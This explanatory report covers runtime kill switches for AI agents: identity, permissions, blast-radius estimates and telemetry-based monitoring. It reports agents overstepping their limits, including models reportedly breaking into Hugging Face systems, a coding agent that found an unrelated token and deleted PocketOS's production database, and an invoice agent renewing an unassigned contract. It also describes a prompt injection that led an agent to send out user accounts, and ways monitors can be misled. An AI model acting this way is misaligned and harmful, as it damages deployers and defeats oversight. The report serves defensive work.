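# Runtime kill switches for AI agents: how enforcement tied to identity and permissions is supposed to work

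## What is a runtime kill switch for an AI agent, and why tie it to identity?

A runtime kill switch stops an AI agent while it is working. The switch may end the agent's program, cut its network connections, or take away the accounts and permissions it uses to reach databases, payment systems and other software. Many of the products and standards proposals of 2026 rely on taking away access, because an agent needs that access to act on other systems.

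An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through outside tools, with little or no human approval of each step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also stresses that agents make decisions autonomously and act "with limited human supervision". Besides the model, the agent includes ordinary software called the harness, which gives the model its instructions, collects its output and acts on that output.

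*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The harness, a conventional program, sends the model the information relevant to the task, including the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results so far. The model returns text that selects a tool. The harness calls the tool, adds the result to the material for the model, and repeats the process until the model or the program's own logic ends the task. The model never contacts an outside system directly. Each request to one is a tool call, which the harness makes from the model's text and other conventional programs can then accept or refuse.

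### Who holds the switch

A runtime kill switch of this kind belongs to the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent. A bank, for example, could use it to stop one misbehaving assistant while leaving forty others running.

A developer's shutdown works on the model instead. The company that built the model stops running it, and every customer's agents that depend on it lose the component that chooses their actions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would require the largest developers to keep that ability. For a deployer with one misbehaving agent, such a shutdown also stops the agents that are working properly, and it leaves the misbehaving agent's accounts and credentials valid.

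Training a model to accept shutdown is different from both. The developer tries to shape the model's behaviour so that it does not resist or evade being stopped, whereas a deployer's switch should work even if the model does not cooperate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, says controls should remain effective even when agents are "mistaken or misaligned".

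When a company buys agents as part of another company's software, it is less clear who owns them. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Billy Hurley asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut them off. OpenAI says a platform that stores or brokers credentials must protect and enforce the access it provides, while the customer decides how much access to grant.

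### Why the subject rose in 2026

The idea of tying a kill switch to identity predates the products. In 2023 Kevin Bocek, then at the security company Venafi, argued in ITPro's *AI needs 'kill switch' and open source influence to remain safe* that businesses should authenticate each call to an AI model and cut illegitimate connections based on identity. NIST took up agent identity in February 2026 with its concept paper, which drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

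The subject became urgent in July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing. Within days, two members of the House introduced their bill, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Vendors moved about as quickly. Help Net Security covered JetStream Security's product on 27 July in *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), and Straiker announced another on 4 August in a press release, *As AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026). CrowdStrike, also a security company, launched its own later in the year.

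### One tool call, from model output to database change

Suppose a company runs a customer support agent, and a customer writes that she has moved house. The agent has to change one row in the customer database.

For a kill switch to target a particular agent, the agent needs an identity, meaning an account or cryptographic credential that other systems use to recognise it. Kasselman and colleagues separate the identifier, which is a unique name, from the credential, which ties the name to a cryptographic key. Any program can copy the name, so the name alone doesn't prove identity. They reject static API keys, the fixed secret strings that programs often present instead. Such a key doesn't identify the program using it, works for anyone who has it, and tends to stay valid for a long time.

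A permission is a rule that lets an identity do a certain thing to a certain resource, such as changing a customer's address but not deleting the customer. Permissions usually allow more than the task requires. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for the renewal. The vendor and the amount may both fall within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody assigned the agent to do.

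An access token is a digital pass, usually valid for a limited time, that a separate authorization server issues and the agent presents with its requests. In the form Kasselman and colleagues describe, the token contains the agent's identifier, the identifier of any user the agent acts for, and other fields such as the scope of access.

With these in place, the address change runs as follows.

1. The model returns text that names a tool for updating addresses, with the customer's number and her new address.
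2. The harness turns this text into a request. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An example from the Agentic AI Foundation shows how little such a request contains: a method called "tools/call", the name of the tool, its arguments, and some details of the protocol version and the calling program.
3. The harness attaches the access token. The model should never hold it. Kasselman and colleagues forbid that outright, because an attacker could plant instructions in a document the model reads (prompt injection) and so get the model to disclose the token.
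4. The request leaves the machine and crosses the network. If the company has set up a gateway, an intermediary server for such traffic, the request passes through it.
5. The request arrives at an MCP server, the program that offers the tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a protected server takes requests that carry access tokens from the authorization server. In the version of July 2026 each request is self-contained, and the server validates it without relying on protocol-level state from an earlier one. Every call is therefore a fresh chance to refuse.
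6. The MCP server connects to the database, which checks the permissions of the account that is connecting and writes the new address. The result travels back to the harness, and the loop continues.

An operator could have stopped the change at any of five places.

| Place | How the operator stops the call there |
|---|---|
| The process | End the harness, so that it sends no request |
| The credential | Make the token or the account behind it invalid, and issue no new tokens |
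| The gateway | Block the agent's requests on their way to the tool |
| The network | Close the connection or bar the destination, whatever token the request carries |
| The receiving system | Refuse the request at the MCP server or the database |

Products called kill switches act at different points. JetStream says its switch revokes an agent's access rights. CrowdStrike's switch stops the agent at a gateway, prevents it from relaunching and cuts its access to the company network; ending the program on the machine where it runs is "planned next", according to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*. OpenAI wants responders to be able to both stop execution and revoke authority. It treats these as separate operations because ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way.

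The last step of the example is more complicated in practice. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical deployment may involve a user, a host application, several clients and servers, one or more authorization servers, and the databases and services behind them. An MCP server should exchange the agent's token for a new one rather than pass it along to the database, since each extra holder is another chance of theft. Mukhija and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond Human Identity*, describe an existing standard for this exchange that lets the new token record both the agent and the user it represents. If the MCP server instead connects with one general account of its own, the database records only the server, so the database administrator cannot block this agent alone.

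### Decision point and enforcement point

A person or system has to decide that an agent's call should stop, and something has to stop it. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), which Mukhija and Gupta apply to agents, assigns these jobs to separate components. The decision point decides whether to allow an action, and the enforcement point lets the action through or blocks it.

NIST compares the policy decision point and policy enforcement point to an airport security checkpoint. Passengers go through it once, and after that everyone near the gates is trusted equally. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so NIST wants the trusted area to be as small as possible and the checkpoint to be close to whatever it protects.

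In the address example, the authorization server decides when it issues the token, and the MCP server enforces that decision when it checks the token. Mukhija and Gupta instead want the decision point to evaluate every request afresh, based on the agent's identity, the chain of people and programs that passed authority to it, its registered purpose and the current circumstances. The enforcement point would then apply the decision before the tool runs. The decision point would get the telemetry (a live record of activity) and other data it needs from what NIST's *Glossary* calls a policy information point.

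In these terms, a kill switch reverses an earlier decision to approve access. When the decision point in NIST's model reverses an approval, it signals the enforcement point to shut down the connection. The switch therefore works only if an enforcement point at one of the five places is in the path of the call and acts on the new decision.

### The case for identity

An agent can change something outside its own process only if another system accepts its request. For example, it can change a customer's address only if a database accepts a write from an account with permission to make it. If every such system rejects the agent's requests, its outside effects stop because each call fails, even though the program may keep running and the model may keep selecting tools.

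In 2025 Bocek, by then at CyberArk, which sells identity security, wrote in SC Media's *An identity security crisis looms in the age of agentic AI* that the kill switch is "identity activated". His employer had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on him. If the switch is tied to identity, the operator doesn't have to find the machine an agent runs on, which helps when agents are scattered over laptops, cloud servers and vendors' platforms. The operator can also stop agents selectively. JetStream claims that because each agent carries its own access rights, its product can cut off one agent, leave the rest working and restore the access later. The same logic holds wherever agents really do have separate identities.

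SC Media's August 2026 commentary, *A 'kill switch' law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario*, attributes every major incident of the year to agents that had more access than anyone intended, which people discovered only after the agents had used it. It argues that identities an operator can revoke automatically would do more good than a law about shutting down models. But it concedes that by the time anyone uses a kill switch of any kind, the agent has already acted. Revoking an agent's identity can prevent further database writes, but it doesn't undo earlier ones.

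The phrase "outside its own process" also needs careful interpretation. A harness on an employee's laptop may run shell commands and alter files with the operating system rights of whoever started it. Those rights are also a form of access, and revoking the agent's token for the customer database doesn't remove them.

### Access that nobody has attributed to the agent

An identity-based kill switch can cut off only the access that the operator knows about and can attribute to the agent. Bocek gives the example of the earlier software robots that companies used for office work. He writes that virtually all of them share credentials or impersonate employees, so security teams can hardly tell which robot did what. If ten agents use one key, the operator can't revoke it to stop one agent without stopping all ten.

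Mukhija and Gupta cite 2025 survey research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 51 per cent of organisations reported no clear ownership for AI identities and 16 per cent did not track the creation of new AI credentials. Practice may have changed since then, but a company that does not track new credentials cannot be sure of revoking them all. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made a related objection to CrowdStrike's launch in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, saying that stopping an agent is easier than "knowing which one to stop, in time".

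The usual remedy, recommended by practitioners who spoke to IT Brew, is for companies to inventory their agents and give each one an identity separate from that of the person who launched it, with permissions only for its task. Standards for doing so are still being developed. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues but not finished it, and NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists its project as soliciting comments.

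Keeping an agent's permissions in order does not help with access that nobody granted. IT Brew reports that in the July breach, OpenAI's model got into Hugging Face's internal systems by exploiting vulnerabilities. A list of the agent's permissions would not show that kind of route.

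## How do permission and reachability data show what an agent could do?

An operator needs to estimate what an agent could damage before choosing which access to remove. A permission graph maps what each identity may do to each resource, including through rights inherited from roles and groups. Reachability data list the systems the agent can connect to over the network, regardless of its permissions. Operators combine the two to estimate the agent's blast radius, which is the set of systems and data it could affect if it misbehaved.

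### Building a permission graph

A graph in this sense is a set of nodes joined by links called edges. The nodes are identities, groups, roles and resources. An edge might record that an account belongs to a group, or that a role allows a certain action on a certain resource. Veza's *Core Concepts*, a glossary from a company that sells such graphs, defines a group as a collection of users with the same permissions and a role as a collection of permissions.

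At an invented company, an administrator put a pricing agent's account in a group for pricing tools. The group holds a role called "order reader", which lets the agent read orders even though nobody gave its account a direct right to the order system. Software discovers this right by starting at the agent and following the edges from account to group to role to resource. It follows every other route out of the account in the same way and collects the rights it finds. Then it removes whatever a restriction forbids, such as a rule that denies the group all orders from one country. The rights that remain are the agent's effective permissions.

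In many clouds, an account can temporarily take on a role, and that role may be able to take on another. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) notes that an attacker who starts with few privileges may chain several such steps to reach valuable resources, so its model searches paths of many hops. Two routes can also lead to the same right, so deleting one leaves the right in place. VERA, a scheme covered in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), deliberately keeps access to a shared agent when it revokes a single edge, as long as at least one independent path remains valid.

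Veza has published the path it traces from agents to data on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to run internal workflows. These agents have no permissions of their own and each acts through a ServiceNow user account, so the path runs from the agent to the user, then to a role, and then to tables and records. An administrator can then use one query to find which agents can write to a given table, instead of checking each agent's settings by hand.

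Working out the restrictions is harder than following the edges. Veza says Amazon's cloud takes more than a dozen steps to decide whether an identity may act, combining policies on both the identity and the resource, inherited roles and conditions. Other clouds and applications have their own rules and names for permissions, so Veza translates the raw permissions into a common set. Veza's *Effective Permissions* sorts them into data permissions (reading, writing, creating or deleting business content), metadata permissions (the same actions on configurations and access rules) and other permissions, such as rebooting a machine.

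This translation labels both reading a file in Amazon's storage service and reading a password in its secrets store as "DataRead", because both services store the content. The shared label hides a difference in blast radius, since the file may be just a price list while the password may open another system. Anyone looking for agents that could pick up new credentials has to check the raw permission or the type of resource.

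Veza's *Query Mode* describes two views of an identity's permissions. The default view shows what the identity can do after all restrictions, and the second shows the configured roles, memberships and bindings before those restrictions. Some potential rights appear only in the second view. For example, Microsoft's cloud lets a company make an account eligible for a role, such as administrator, that the account doesn't currently hold. The default view leaves that role out, although the account might activate it tomorrow. But the second view also includes rights that a deny rule blocks, so an operator who wants to know what an agent could do needs to check both.

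### Collecting reachability data

A common way to learn how systems connect is to monitor network traffic. Lansweeper's *Discover assets with the traffic sensor* lists the usual methods. A network switch can copy its traffic to a spare port (port mirroring, or SPAN), a small device on the cable can copy it (a tap), or routers and switches can export summaries of it (flow records). Tenable's monitor uses a mirrored port or a tap, and the company says the monitor tracks which systems communicate on which ports and detects new machines as they join.

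Armis, which ServiceNow also owns, takes a similar approach. Its *Network-Based Asset Discovery (Agentless) Solution* describes sensors on the customer's premises that collect traffic passively. "Agentless" means that no monitoring program is installed on the devices, and is unrelated to AI agents. Where a network has many taps, Armis (2025) adds equipment that merges and filters the copied traffic before its platform analyses it. Passive collection suits hospitals and factories, where a scan might disturb a device that people depend on.

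Listening to network traffic finds only connections that somebody has used. Suppose the pricing agent has never contacted the customer database, although the firewall would let it. A sensor has no traffic between them to record, yet that unused connection may be the most important one on the network for judging what the agent *could* do. To find it, the operator has to read the firewall and routing rules or try the connection, roughly as an active scanner would. The attempt should come from the agent's own machine, because a firewall may treat other machines differently.

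Passive monitoring also misses some connections that are in use. Asimily's *Beyond SPAN*, a blog post from another vendor, says that some conversations never show up on mirrored ports and recommends adding flow records. An agent that runs inside a software vendor's cloud and changes records there may send no traffic through the customer's switches.

### Why an operator needs both

An agent can't use a permission without a network path to the system it covers. For example, a pricing agent may have permission to read shipping rates while a firewall blocks every connection to the shipping system. That permission still belongs on a cleanup list, because a firewall change could make it usable. The network excludes much less when services are on the public internet. An agent with open internet access can reach nearly all of them, so permissions are the main barrier.

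An agent may also be able to use a target that it can reach but has no permission to access. The target may require no login, or it may have a vulnerability, as Hugging Face's systems did in July. It may also accept the request on somebody else's authority. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines this last case in MCP servers. After a legitimate user authorises the server once, an attacker's agent sends it tool calls from elsewhere, and the server carries them out under the existing authorisation. The attacker never obtains a credential. A permission graph would show no route from the attacker's agent to the resources behind the server, yet the agent can use them. The paper attributes the problem to the way developers build these servers, not to the protocol itself.

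MCP servers make permission data less reliable, even for agents with proper access. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent that authenticates to such a server implicitly gains every tool the server exposes, with no separate credential check for each tool. A graph that shows only that the agent may connect to the server omits those tools and the data they can reach.

### Calculating the blast radius

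Researchers don't agree on one definition of blast radius. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in agent systems, reports that some researchers count every resource an identity can access in a permission graph, while others use network or data-flow reachability. For a kill switch, it makes sense to use both and to include credentials the agent could pick up along the way, which means repeating the calculation as each new credential adds access.

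1. List the systems that the agent's credentials open and that it has a network path to.
2. Collect any further credentials the agent could read in those systems.
3. Add the systems those credentials open, again only where a path exists.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass adds nothing.

In symbols, let $N$ be the systems the agent has a path to, $K_0$ its own credentials, and $P(K)$ the systems that credentials $K$ open. Pass $n+1$ gives $S_{n+1} = N \cap P(K_n)$, and $K_{n+1}$ is $K_n$ plus every credential the agent could read in $S_{n+1}$. Neither set shrinks and a company has a finite number of systems, so the loop must end.

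The pricing agent has permission to use four systems: prices, orders, logs and shipping rates. It has network paths to the first three. It also has paths to a build server, where the company assembles its software, and to a customer database, though it has no permission to use either. A developer left a key to the customer database in the order system, where the agent can read it.

| System | The agent's own permission | Network path | First pass | Second pass |
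|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Yes | Yes | In | In |
| Orders | Yes | Yes | In | In |
| Logs | Yes | Yes | In | In |
| Shipping rates | Yes | No | Out | Out |
| Build server | No | Yes | Out | Out |
| Customer database | No | Yes | Out | In, with the key from the order system |

The first pass gives three systems. The second adds the customer database, which the key opens, making four. If that database contains no further keys, a third pass adds nothing and the calculation stops.

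Permissions alone would also give four systems, but not the same four. That list includes shipping rates, which the agent can't reach, and leaves out the customer database, which is probably the system the company would most want to protect. Network paths alone would give five systems.

Small facts can change the result. If the build server needed no login, it would join the set, along with any keys it holds. If the agent could also run programs there, the server's own network paths would count too. If one of those paths led to the shipping system, the agent's idle permission would become usable. The four steps above leave this out because they count only paths from the agent's own machine. A fuller version would enlarge $N$ on each pass.

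The calculation assumes that the agent finds and uses every key. Most agents on most days would not do this, so with complete data the result is close to a worst case. But at least one agent has gone looking for keys. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an agent doing a routine task on 24 April 2026 for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, an area for testing code, when it hit a credential mismatch. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), it then searched the code and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* adds that the token was broadly scoped, and that a single call to the company's infrastructure provider deleted the production database and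 all the backups on the same storage volumes.

This account comes largely from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. If it is right, the first pass for that agent would have covered the staging environment and the code files, and the production database would have appeared only in the second. A list of the systems the agent's task required would therefore have left out the database that was at risk.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) aims to guarantee that the blast radius can't grow when one agent hands work to another. It gives each agent in the chain a scope and a budget. Every resource has a score between 0 and 1 for how much damage it could add, and an agent may use a resource only if it is within the agent's scope and its score doesn't exceed the remaining budget. If the ceiling is 0.8 and 0.5 has been used, the agent can use only resources in its scope that score 0.3 or less. The paper's rules require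 each agent's scope to lie within that of the agent above it, and they never let the ceiling rise. The paper then proves by induction that every agent's maximum blast radius lies within that of the agent before it.

The proof covers only authority passed down the chain, not a key left in a forgotten file, which a service can accept without checking the chain. The guarantee therefore holds in practice only if every route to a resource goes through the component that enforces the scopes and budgets.

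A more direct remedy is to keep keys where agents can't read them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems in which an intermediary holds the service credentials. One of these, MiniScope, forwards an agent's requests during a session without exposing reusable credentials to the agent. If the invented company had done this for its order system, the second pass would have added nothing and the blast radius would have stayed at three.

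### Veza and Armis

ServiceNow now owns a source of permission data and a source of reachability data. It completed its purchase of Veza on 2 March 2026 and of Armis on 20 April, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts six autonomous security products built on Armis and Veza* (2026). It paid $7.75 billion for Armis and reportedly $1.3 billion for Veza.

In its job advertisement *Staff Data Platform Software Engineer, Graph*, ServiceNow says Veza has "over 30 billion access permissions under management". ServiceNow also says Armis tracks nearly 7 billion devices. These are the company's own figures for volume. They don't show what share of a customer's permissions and devices the products miss, which would tell that customer more.

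ServiceNow says both graphs feed its Context Engine, which links assets and identities to the services and teams that depend on them. TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'* reported from a briefing in April that Armis's network monitoring would detect AI systems automatically, and that the engine would compare their permissions in Veza with their activity on the network. A demonstration at the same briefing showed the blast radius of a compromised agent, and a workflow then disabled the agent. By August, SiliconANGLE was reporting on one product that uses Armis technology to model the paths an attacker could take through industrial and medical networks, and another that uses Veza technology to control agents' access.

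These are the right inputs. ServiceNow says on its product page that Veza calculates the blast radius of agents, but the page doesn't explain how. A buyer would want to know whether the result includes systems that an agent can access only with a stored key, since otherwise it would omit the pricing agent's customer database. The buyer would also want to know whether it counts network paths that nobody has used yet, because if it doesn't, the database could be missing even if the software found the key.

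### How old the data are

ServiceNow promotes the graph as current, and Help Net Security's *ServiceNow strengthens enterprise AI security with Autonomous Security & Risk platform* repeats the description "continuous, real-time map". But Veza's glossary calls the graph "a time-bound snapshot", and the technical documentation supports the glossary.

Veza's *Extraction and Discovery Intervals* explains that the software periodically connects to each source and copies its permissions. The default interval is one hour for most sources, six hours for the data platform Snowflake, and 24 hours for the file services SharePoint and Box. Customers can set it anywhere from one hour to 30 days, measured from the end of one collection to the start of the next. With a one-hour interval, if a collection ends at 9:00 and an administrator gives the pricing agent a new role at 9:05, the next collection starts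 no earlier than 10:00 and must finish before the role appears. With SharePoint's default, the role would not appear until the following morning at the earliest. An agent that exists only for a twenty-minute job may be created and deleted between two collections.

An operator can start a collection by hand, for example when they suspect an agent, and it goes ahead of the scheduled ones in the queue. But a full collection from Okta, a widely used login service, can take several hours. Customers can schedule collections at most once an hour, and Veza warns that short intervals can exceed source systems' request limits and make collection slower overall.

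Outdated permission data can make the estimated blast radius too large if they still include a right that an administrator has removed, or too small if they omit one that someone has just granted. Underestimating is worse for a kill switch because the operator may leave the newly granted access in place. A traffic sensor can record a new connection almost at once, but only after the agent has made it.

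### Accounts outside the graph

A permission graph covers only the systems that someone has connected to it. ServiceNow says Veza has more than 325 integrations. For any other system, the customer lists the identities, permissions and resources in a format Veza provides and uploads the list. If nobody uploads it, the system's accounts are missing from the graph.

Even a connected system can have accounts that no one manages, such as those left over from former employees or finished projects. Developers also write passwords directly into programs, where no central directory lists them. Help Net Security's *Orchid Security targets AI agent risk with drift detection and kill switches* repeats Orchid Security's claim that 57 per cent of enterprise identity is "unseen and unmanaged". Orchid sells tools for finding such accounts, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure the unseen part precisely.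 ServiceNow's *The enterprise identity control plane is here* cites a survey by another vendor, CyberArk, which found more than 80 machine identities for every human one, nearly half of them with sensitive or privileged access.

Where the errors fall matters more than the exact numbers, because the blast-radius loop grows through stored keys and forgotten accounts, the entries a graph is most likely to lack. If the underlying records are current, an estimate of four systems therefore means the agent could reach at least four. Keys that still work after an operator has revoked the agent's own access widen the gap between the estimate and what the agent can actually reach.

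### Agents that borrow a user's rights

Some agents have no fixed set of permissions to map. On ServiceNow, an agent can run as a dedicated account with its own roles, or in Dynamic User mode, where it takes on the rights of whoever invokes it. In *ServiceNow’s president says acquiring identity and access management platform Veza will help* (Kahn, 2025), the company's president, Amit Zavery, gives the example of an agent that queries a personnel database. It might see salaries when it works for a senior manager and only basic benefits data when it works for a junior employee. For someone in the personnel department, it might also need to write to the database.

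An agent that acts with its user's permissions has a different blast radius for each user. Before it runs, the only way to estimate that radius is to combine the permissions of everyone who may invoke it. If one of them is an administrator, the estimate is very large, even if the administrator never uses the agent. Once the agent is running, only its current user's permissions matter, but these usually go well beyond the task. Limiting the agent's permissions to a single task would reduce its blast radius.

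Agents can also borrow permissions from each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks a second agent that has it to act instead. The second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. This is a version of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its valid rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the same term for agents that outsiders trick into misusing their own credentials.

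A blast-radius calculation can account for this by adding an edge from each agent to every other agent that accepts its requests. If the pricing agent can instruct a billing agent, the pricing agent's set should include whatever the billing agent can do on request. Those edges are difficult to find. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that delegation between agents is often implicit, so there may be no record of it to import. The paper calls the result "authority drift", meaning that by the time a request reaches a tool, the permission behind it has become broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than the one somebody granted at the start of the task.

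## How does live telemetry turn that map into a decision to stop an agent?

Permission and reachability data look the same whether an agent is doing its job or emptying a database. To decide whether to stop it, an operator also needs telemetry on the agent's tool calls, network traffic, processes, and model inputs and outputs. Software can compare each new event with the map to determine which agent caused it, whether that agent had permission, and what it could reach next. Every source of telemetry omits some information, so how well this works depends heavily on which sources the operator uses.

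### Four sources and their gaps

Developers can add code to an agent's program that records a trace, a list of timed steps such as a prompt, a model's reply and a tool call. Traces are usually the best evidence of why an agent did something, because they include the text the model read and wrote. ServiceNow bought Traceloop for this kind of monitoring. According to Techzine (2026), such monitoring needs either support from the platform that runs the agent or changes to the application's code. When ServiceNow announced its expanded product in May, Amazon's and Microsoft's agent platforms recorded detailed traces by default, and Google's did so once a customer turned the feature on. An agent that a company ran in its own container had no monitoring by default. Agents inside other vendors' business software were even harder to monitor, since those vendors had little reason to open up their platforms.

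An application trace also tends to miss what happens inside other programs. It may record that the agent ran a script successfully, but not which files the script opened. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out that a single shell command can escape this kind of monitoring.

The operating system can record what the trace misses, including each program that starts, each file it opens and each connection it makes. But these records don't show why each event happened. As Zheng and colleagues note, an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same at this level as a compromised agent writing a malicious one.

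Gateways log the requests that pass through them and miss any that take another route. ServiceNow's *Security & privacy tab in AI Control Tower* describes a dashboard that covers agents' interactions with MCP servers, with charts that separate authorised access attempts from failed ones. Some gateways sit between the agent and the model instead of between the agent and its tools, so they record the text in which the model selects a tool but not what the tool then did.

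Network sensors can show that two machines communicated, but encryption usually hides the content. If two agents run on one machine, the traffic alone may not show which of them made a connection.

### Linking the model's words to the machine's actions

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to capture both the reasons and the actions without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. One program attaches to the agent's encryption library and copies the agent's exchanges with the model while they are unencrypted. Another records new processes, file access and network connections.

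AgentSight links the two records in three ways. It records which process started which, so it can trace a command back to the agent that started it. It looks for system events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply. It also compares the reply with the details of each event, so it can match a file name in the text to the opening of that file. A second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, then reads the combined record and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

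To test AgentSight, the researchers asked a coding agent to download and build a C program. The project's instructions sent the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt got it to read the machine's list of user accounts and send the list to an outside server. The prompt presented this as a step in the build. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

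This was a single attack. The researchers do not report how often the second model flags ordinary sessions, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. The average slowdown was 2.9 per cent across three programming tasks, each run three times with AgentSight and three times without.

The second model runs asynchronously, which keeps the slowdown small because the agent doesn't wait for its verdict, but the account list may be gone by the time the verdict arrives. The links between records can also fail. If an agent schedules a job for midnight, the operating system's scheduler starts it outside the agent's process tree and long after the half-second window has closed. And an operator can install AgentSight only on machines it controls, so it can't use the tool to monitor agents running inside another vendor's service.

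### Attributing events to agents and people

An event can trigger a kill switch only if the operator knows which agent caused it. The event record should also identify the person the agent acts for, since reading a salary table may be normal for a personnel manager's agent but alarming for anyone else's.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains how to record both. MuleSoft sells software for connecting business systems, and the product described here monitors traffic between agents and models. The customer gives each agent its own identity and sets up the login service to put the agent's identifier and the person's identity in every token. The gateway validates the token before using either. MuleSoft records the person's identity for attribution only, so the salary example would need a separate check.

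MuleSoft's detection policy and its kill switch each read the agent's identifier from a field that the customer chooses, and the kill switch compares identifiers character by character. If the customer chooses different fields for the two, an operator who quarantines a flagged agent could block an identifier that the agent never presents.

According to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*, its agents run in Dynamic User mode by default, with the rights of whoever invokes them. ServiceNow says this mode preserves that person's identity in the audit trail. The trail also needs a separate entry for the agent, because otherwise an operator can't tell the person's own actions from those the agent took in their name.

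Attribution is often missing altogether. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* describes agents that teams run on Amazon's AgentCore platform without registering them with the company's login service. Their tokens identify a piece of software, but not the token's issuer, the person behind the request or the agent's owner. Okta also warns about coding assistants that connect with keys stored in configuration files, because security teams often can't see which agent used which system or on whose behalf. Okta sells a remedy for both problems, so it has an interest in finding them, but Bocek described much the same shared keys and impersonation among office robots.

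Shared accounts weaken detection as well as attribution. Suppose ten agents use one account and each makes 100 calls an hour. If one of them triples its calls to 300, the account's total rises from 1,000 to 1,200, a 20 per cent increase that could be normal variation.

### Rules, statistics and a second model

A fixed rule can catch an agent that attempts something outside its permitted scope. ServiceNow's view of access issues, for example, shows the agent, the operation, the resource and the number of refusals. A single refusal may only mean that a tool is misconfigured, but fifty refusals from different systems within a minute look more like an agent trying to find access it can use, so a sensible rule includes a count and a time limit. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a related mechanism, the circuit breaker, which halts an agent without human intervention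 when it exceeds a limit on spending or request rate.

If the permission graph doesn't yet include a newly granted role, a fixed rule based on the graph will flag legitimate calls as violations. The rule also covers only what somebody thought to write down. OpenAI's invoice agent, for example, could have paid for the unassigned renewal without breaking any limit on vendor or amount.

Statistics may catch harmful behaviour inside the permitted scope. Say the invented company's pricing agent usually reads 200 orders an hour, with a standard deviation of 40, and one afternoon it reads 2,000. The monitor calculates how far the new figure lies from the average:

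$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{2000-200}{40}=45$$

Here $x$ is the new figure, $\mu$ the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A result of 45 is extraordinary, but a data theft or the first morning of a sale could produce it, and the calculation can't distinguish between them. It also needs a history, which an agent that exists for twenty minutes doesn't have. It works best when harm takes many actions, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database with a single call.

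Agents are harder to measure this way than conventional programs because the model may choose different tools for the same task. The more an agent's normal behaviour varies, the larger a deviation must be for the monitor to detect it.

Vendors use another model to judge attacks that are apparent only from the meaning of a text. MuleSoft supplies definitions for prompt injection, leaks of personal data and privilege escalation (gaining more rights than one should have). Customers can add rules by writing their own prompts. MuleSoft calls these "anomalies", but the settings are prompts for an evaluator, not a statistical baseline. If the customer adds no rules, the product forwards every request and detects nothing.

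A judging model can flag harmless text or miss harmful text. It also has to read material that an attacker may have written, so the attacker can try to mislead the judging model as well as the agent.

### From an event to a response

The invented company's pricing agent could read a forgotten customer database key stored in the order system. Suppose it uses that key to copy 40,000 customer records. Software that joins the telemetry to the map would take the following steps.

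1. **Event.** The database logs a login by an account named "import" and a read of 40,000 records.
2. **Identity.** The "import" account belongs to the developer who left the key behind. To find the real source, the software needs another record, such as a connection from the pricing agent's machine at the same moment or a family tree of processes like AgentSight's.
3. **Permission.** The pricing agent has no right to use the customer database, so the read is outside its scope. If the software had skipped the previous step, it would have looked up "import", found that this account may read the database, and raised no alarm.
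4. **Reachable systems.** The agent now holds a second working credential. The software adds the customer database to the blast radius and checks whether it contains further keys.
5. **Severity.** The read was outside the agent's scope, it was very large, and it involved personal data. Each fact raises the rating by an amount that somebody had to choose in advance.
6. **Response.** An administrator or an automatic policy cuts off the agent. The company also has to cancel the developer's key, which works whether or not the agent's own account is active.

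Attribution is the weak point in this sequence. If it is wrong, every later lookup uses the wrong account, and the result can still look normal.

### ServiceNow's pricing agent

ServiceNow showed journalists a workflow of this kind at a press briefing on 28 April 2026 and demonstrated another version at its annual conference on 5 May. The fullest account of the briefing comes from The AI Economy (2026), a newsletter whose author attended the conference as ServiceNow's guest.

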